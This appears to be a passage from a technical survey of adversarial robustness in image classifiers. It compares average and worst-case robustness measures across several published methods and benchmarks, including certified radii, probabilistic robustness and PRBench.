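Although DyART was designed to favour small margins, its clearest gains were among large ones. At 2/255, it is only 0.13 points better than plain adversarial training, about the size of the reported variation of 0.12 to 0.14 points. Its advantage grows to 1.49 points at 8/255 and 4.67 points at 16/255, where DyART scores 20.79% and plain adversarial training scores 16.12%.

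GAIRAT leaves more images very fragile than plain adversarial training does, even though it gives such images extra weight. Under GAIRAT, 9.9% of all test images are classified correctly but fail within a distance of 2/255, compared with 6.6% under plain adversarial training and 9.0% under MMA. These figures are clean accuracy minus robust accuracy at 2/255.

Relative to the median, however, the lower tail barely differs between methods. Between 22% and 24% of correctly classified images have margins below half the median, even though the median ranges from 7.2/255 to 10.9/255. The shares were similar for Paiton and colleagues' ℓ2 margins, after both standard and adversarial training. Five budgets are too few to reveal differences among the smallest margins, and AutoAttack may overestimate the robustness of some methods more than others. Still, these methods shifted the whole distribution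 of margins much more than they changed its lower tail relative to the median.

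## Average robustness against worst-case robustness

A training method that shifts the whole distribution of margins upward raises average robustness but may leave the most fragile inputs easy to attack. Whether that matters depends on what "average" and "worst case" mean, and researchers use both terms in two senses. They can average over inputs, where the worst case is the most fragile input, or over the possible perturbations of a single input, where the worst case is the most damaging perturbation.

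| | Average over inputs | Most fragile input |
|---|---|---|
| Average over perturbations | Accuracy under random noise | Lowest accuracy under noise for any input |
| Most damaging perturbation | Robust accuracy, mean margin | Smallest margin |

Adversarial training mixes the two. Its objective takes the worst perturbation of each image and then averages over the images.

### Averaging over inputs

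Suppose a classifier has margins of 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 on five inputs, in units of 1/255. The table compares two ways to improve it.

| | Mean margin | Smallest margin | Robust accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 10 | 4 | 60% |
| Add 10 to the largest margin | 12 | 4 | 60% |
| Add 5 to the smallest margin | 11 | 7 | 80% |

The first change gives higher mean robustness than the second, but an attacker with a budget of 8 succeeds as often as before. The second change halves that attacker's successes. At a budget of 20, the first change is better, because only the classifier with the first change has an input that withstands the attack.

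### The minimum and the average in standard training

In 2019 Wu and Yu argued that standard training trades a lower average margin for a higher minimum margin. They define the minimum as the smallest signed margin in the dataset and the average as the mean unsigned distance to the decision boundary.

Wu and Yu's cleanest evidence comes from logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 in MNIST. A linear boundary can separate these two classes perfectly. Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro proved that, for such data, gradient descent turns the classifier towards the support vector machine, the linear classifier with the largest possible minimum margin. In the experiment, the minimum margin rose towards this limit, but the average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling even after the training error had reached zero. The test error never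 rose, so overfitting does not explain the fall in average margin.

For a linear classifier without an offset, the average signed margin is largest when the weights point in the direction of the mean of yx, where x is an input and y is its label, +1 or −1. If training starts with all weights at zero, the first step of gradient descent goes in exactly this direction. The average margin is therefore at its maximum after this step, and any later turn towards the support vector machine's direction lowers it.

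For example, a dataset might have three inputs at (4, 0) and one at (0, 3), all with the label +1. After the first step, the margins are about 3.9 for the three easy inputs and 0.7 for the hard one, with a mean of 3.1. In the limit, all four margins are 2.4. Standard training therefore makes robustness more even in this example, and it more than triples the minimum margin while lowering the mean by over a fifth.

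Wu and Yu claim that there appears to be some tension between the minimum margin and the average margin on real data. They point out that the two need not conflict on a highly symmetric dataset, for instance.

### Approximate margins in deep networks

Wu and Yu found a similar pattern in most of the nonlinear networks they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They could not compute exact margins for these networks, so they estimated them by dividing the gap between a network's outputs by the steepest gradient they found at 51,200 random points around each image. Random sampling can miss the steepest point, so the estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. To save computation, they used a random sample of 500 images from the training and test sets.

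The trade-off is harder to interpret when a network makes mistakes, because the smallest signed margin then belongs to a misclassified image. Suppose three images have signed margins of −3, 1 and 4. If the boundary moves so that every distance halves, the minimum rises from −3 to −1.5 and the average distance falls from 2.7 to 1.3. By Wu and Yu's definitions, this is a trade-off between minimum and average, but neither of the correctly classified images has become more robust. Their standard CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer classified only 54% of test images correctly, so this effect could explain at least part of the pattern on test images.

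Wu and Yu added two terms to the training loss to raise the average. One rewards a larger distance between each correctly classified image's internal features and the decision boundary, up to a cap that keeps a few outliers from dominating. The other limits how much the network's layers can amplify a change in the input, so that a larger distance between features also means a larger distance between images. The next table gives their results for networks with one hidden layer. The small and large ℓ2 budgets are 0.5 and 2 for MNIST and 0.1 and 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

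| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, small budget | Robust accuracy, large budget | Estimated mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.24% | 89.26% | 5.06% | 0.80 |
| MNIST, limited amplification only | 95.99% | 91.12% | 34.07% | 1.36 |
| MNIST, both terms | 96.01% | 91.18% | 38.44% | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 54.04% | 39.77% | 9.95% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, limited amplification only | 50.09% | 46.23% | 32.62% | 0.45 |
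| CIFAR-10, both terms | 50.36% | 46.28% | 35.67% | 0.54 |

Most of the increase in the mean margin comes from limiting amplification. The reward for distance adds 0.05 of the 0.61 gained on MNIST and 0.09 of the 0.37 gained on CIFAR-10. The full method also raises robust accuracy at the small budget, so the gains extend beyond images that were already robust. However, both regularised networks misclassify more unmodified images than the standard networks do.

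Some of Wu and Yu's other results are doubtful. Their standard convolutional network for MNIST kept an accuracy of 87.52% at a budget of 2, while their standard network with one hidden layer fell to 5.06%. If 87.52% of images had margins above 2, the mean margin would be at least 1.75, but their estimate is 1.01. The convolutional network's accuracy also fell by only three percentage points as the budget doubled from 1 to 2. The attack may therefore have failed on many images, for example because the gradients were too small to guide it. The regularised version's accuracy barely changed, from 97.60% at a budget of 1 to 97.33% at 2, so its apparent robustness is uncertain too.

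### Why the result does not carry over to adversarial training

Wu and Yu measured margins only in networks trained without adversarial examples. For adversarially trained networks, their comparison gives only robust accuracies, which can't be used to determine the smallest margin. Their result therefore can't show that adversarial training raises the average margin at the expense of the smallest one.

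In the linear case, the effect depends on the perturbation budget. An ℓ2 attack of size ε reduces every input's signed margin by exactly ε, so the classifier with the largest minimum margin is the same with and without the attack. In the example with four inputs, the largest possible minimum margin is 2.4. With any budget below that, the adversarial loss can approach zero as the weights grow. The smallest margin then dominates the loss, so adversarial training favours the same limit as standard training, with all margins at 2.4.

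With a budget of 2.8, no linear classifier without an offset can protect all four inputs. The adversarial loss is lowest for a classifier with margins of about 3.7 on the three easy inputs and 1.1 on the hard one. The mean margin is 3.1 instead of 2.4, but the minimum is less than half as large. Adversarial training with a budget too large for the hardest input can thus raise the average margin while lowering the minimum. Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern: the lower tail shrank at a moderate budget and grew at a very large one.

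### Average certified radius

Research on randomized smoothing shows what can happen when a field judges methods by an average over inputs. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy with a base network and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, and p is at least 0.5, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

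R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R over a test set, with misclassified images counted as zero.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that gains on easy inputs have far too much influence on the average certified radius (ACR). Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image adds the same amount to the ACR, while raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

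They also prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Every noisy copy gets the same label, so the certified radius is limited only by the number of copies used to estimate p. With two equally common classes, σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 copies, the radius is about 3.8 for half the images and zero for the rest, so the ACR is about 1.9. A classifier that labels every image correctly with p = 0.9 has a lower ACR, at most 1.28.

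This objection is partly about which quantity matters. The ACR counts each unit of radius equally, and the imbalance arises when p is converted into a radius. The trivial classifier does protect more images at distances between 1.28 and 3.8 (50% compared with none), but it protects fewer at smaller distances (50% compared with 100%). Because the ACR is a single average, it doesn't show this reversal.

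The curves also cross for real training methods. One of them, SmoothAdv, adds adversarial perturbations to training on noisy images. Comparing it with plain noisy training is therefore another way to see how adversarial training affects spread. The table shows Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for σ = 1. Each radius column gives the share of test images that are correctly classified and certified at that radius.

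| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

Compared with training on noise alone, SmoothAdv raises the average certified radius by 48%, but it also raises the share of images with no certified radius from 48.5% to 56.3%. Among the remaining images, radii are not noticeably more uneven relative to their median. Interpolating between the published radii puts about 26% of these images below half their median radius under both kinds of training. This comparison is indirect, because certified radii are only lower bounds on margins and training on noise differs from standard training.

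Sun and colleagues designed a method to show how easily a focus on easy images can raise the ACR. The method discards images with low p partway through training, samples images with large certified radii more often, and searches for noise that makes the network misclassify images it usually gets right. It achieved the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tested.

Discarding hard images did little harm by itself at the lower noise levels. At σ = 0.25, accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 81.2% at radius 0 and rose from 66.7% to 69.3% at radius 0.25. Lee and colleagues likewise found that leaving out the hardest images improved average robust accuracy. At σ = 1, however, discarding hard images reduced accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%.

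Raising ACR does not always make hard images less robust. On ImageNet at σ = 1, CAT-RS and Gaussian training both have 43.6% certified accuracy at radius 0, and CAT-RS does better at every larger radius reported. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, or the whole distribution of p, and preferring a method outright only if it is better at every radius. In the five-input example, neither change would be preferred outright, because one is better at a budget of 8 and the other at 20.

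### Averaging over perturbations

Margins and certified radii both concern the most damaging perturbation. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead ask that a classifier withstand most perturbations. They draw perturbations δ at random within the budget and call an input robust with tolerance ρ if

P( f(x + δ) = y ) ≥ 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 0.01, the classifier must give the correct label for at least 99% of random perturbations. The other 1% may all cause errors, and an attacker needs only one of them.

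Ideally, training would minimise the loss that only a fraction ρ of perturbations exceed. That is hard to optimise, so Robey and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it, the conditional value at risk. This is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. With 100 random perturbations of an image and ρ = 0.05, it is the average of the five highest losses. Adversarial training instead searches for the single highest loss.

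The two requirements differ greatly in high-dimensional input spaces, because a random perturbation rarely points towards the decision boundary. With the earlier linear classifier, which has weights of equal magnitude on all 3,072 pixel values, an image with a margin of 0.2/255 withstands about 99% of uniformly random perturbations at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while an image with a margin of 20/255 withstands all of them. Both images therefore satisfy probabilistic robustness with a tolerance of 1%, although their margins differ by a factor of 100.

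Robey and colleagues analyze two normally distributed classes in d dimensions. Requiring probabilistic robustness, meaning robustness to all but a fixed fraction of perturbations, adds error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, however small that fraction is. The error added by requiring robustness to every perturbation does not disappear as d grows.

Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 show how far the two measures can diverge.

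| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Images that withstand 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

Probabilistically robust learning does best against random perturbations and worst against PGD. Its lead over adversarial training in the last column comes from higher clean accuracy. Dividing by clean accuracy shows that about 98% of the images the adversarially trained network classifies correctly withstand the noise, compared with 94% for probabilistically robust learning.

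### Results from PRBench

A later benchmark, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), puts this lead in doubt. It compared 229 networks on seven datasets and found that adversarial training generally improves robustness to random perturbations more than methods designed for that purpose. It measures this robustness only on images the network classifies correctly before perturbation, which affects the ranking. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column multiplies the one before it by clean accuracy, so that misclassified images count as failures.

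| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Withstand 99% of noise, correctly classified images | Withstand 99% of noise, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
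| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 98.22% | 81.9% |

The two adversarial methods are clearly the best of the five on correctly classified images, but they are the worst over all images, where training on random noise is best. Zhang and colleagues question Robey and colleagues' code because it includes misclassified images, citing the principle that such images have zero robustness. But that principle is a reason to include these images and score them as zero. Leaving them out favours methods that make more mistakes on clean images.

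Adversarial training has a clear advantage when the noise is stronger than in training. With perturbations of up to 0.12 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, about four times the training limit, the PGD-trained network gives the correct label 94.85% of the time on images it classifies correctly without noise. The figure is 70.48% after training on uniform noise and 47.07% after standard training. The order stays the same if images misclassified without noise count as failures.

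These results also give little sign that adversarial training improves robustness to noise less for fragile images than for others. At the training budget, 5.0% of the standard network's correctly classified images fail on more than a tenth of random perturbations, compared with 0.95% for the PGD-trained network, a drop by a factor of about five. The average failure rate falls by a factor of about six, from 2.4% to 0.4%.

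Olivier and Raj describe probabilistic and adversarial robustness as largely uncorrelated, based on Robey and colleagues' findings. PRBench suggests a one-way relationship, because adversarial training improves both kinds of robustness on correctly classified images, while training on random noise improves only probabilistic robustness and leaves accuracy under AutoAttack at zero.

Olivier and Raj also point out that robust accuracy favours complete protection for some inputs over partial protection for all. They imagine a defence that removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every image, yet has a robust accuracy of 0%. A defence that removes all of them around half the images would score 50%. But if all images started with the same failure rate under random noise, the first defence would cut the average failure rate by 99% and the second by only 50%. Choosing methods by robust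 accuracy can therefore favour uneven protection.

### Choosing a statistic for the threat

Probabilistic robustness is the natural measure when perturbations come from random noise rather than an attacker, with ρ set to the highest acceptable failure rate. For deliberate attacks, the choice of measure depends on who picks the original input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) separates attackers who must alter a given input from those who can submit any input that serves their purpose.

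Someone illegally streaming a boxing match belongs to the first group. The stream must show that match, so the attacker can't switch to footage that is easier to disguise. If the given input is like a random draw from the test data, and the attacker can use any perturbation up to ε, the chance of success is one minus the robust accuracy at ε. How far a margin exceeds ε doesn't affect this chance. The mean margin is more useful if the attacker must alter every input and wants to keep the total perturbation small, because it gives the average amount needed per input.

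The perturbation budget must also match the threat. Gilmer and colleagues note that people who stream matches crop the picture or film a television screen, which changes the image far more than 8/255 per pixel. Robust accuracy at a small ℓ∞ budget is weak evidence of robustness to such attacks.

An attacker who wants to play a hidden command to a voice assistant can use any recording that sounds innocent, so they can try many and pick the most fragile. With a robust accuracy of 99%, an attack on one random input succeeds 1% of the time. If the attacker can choose from 100 independent inputs, the chance that at least one is vulnerable rises to 63%. Average robustness is then a poor guide to the risk, because the least robust inputs matter most. If the attacker is limited to one class of input, such as pictures of cats, the least robust inputs in that class matter most, and worst-class accuracy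 is a better guide than overall accuracy.

The smallest margin in a test set is still a poor statistic for this threat. It depends on a single image and on the size of the test set, and an attacker may find more fragile inputs elsewhere. A low quantile, as Kielhöfer and colleagues propose, is more stable, but for this threat it should give misclassified inputs a margin of zero, because an attacker who can choose the input can submit one of those unchanged. The 1% quantile is therefore zero for the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in PRBench, which misclassifies 16% of clean test images.
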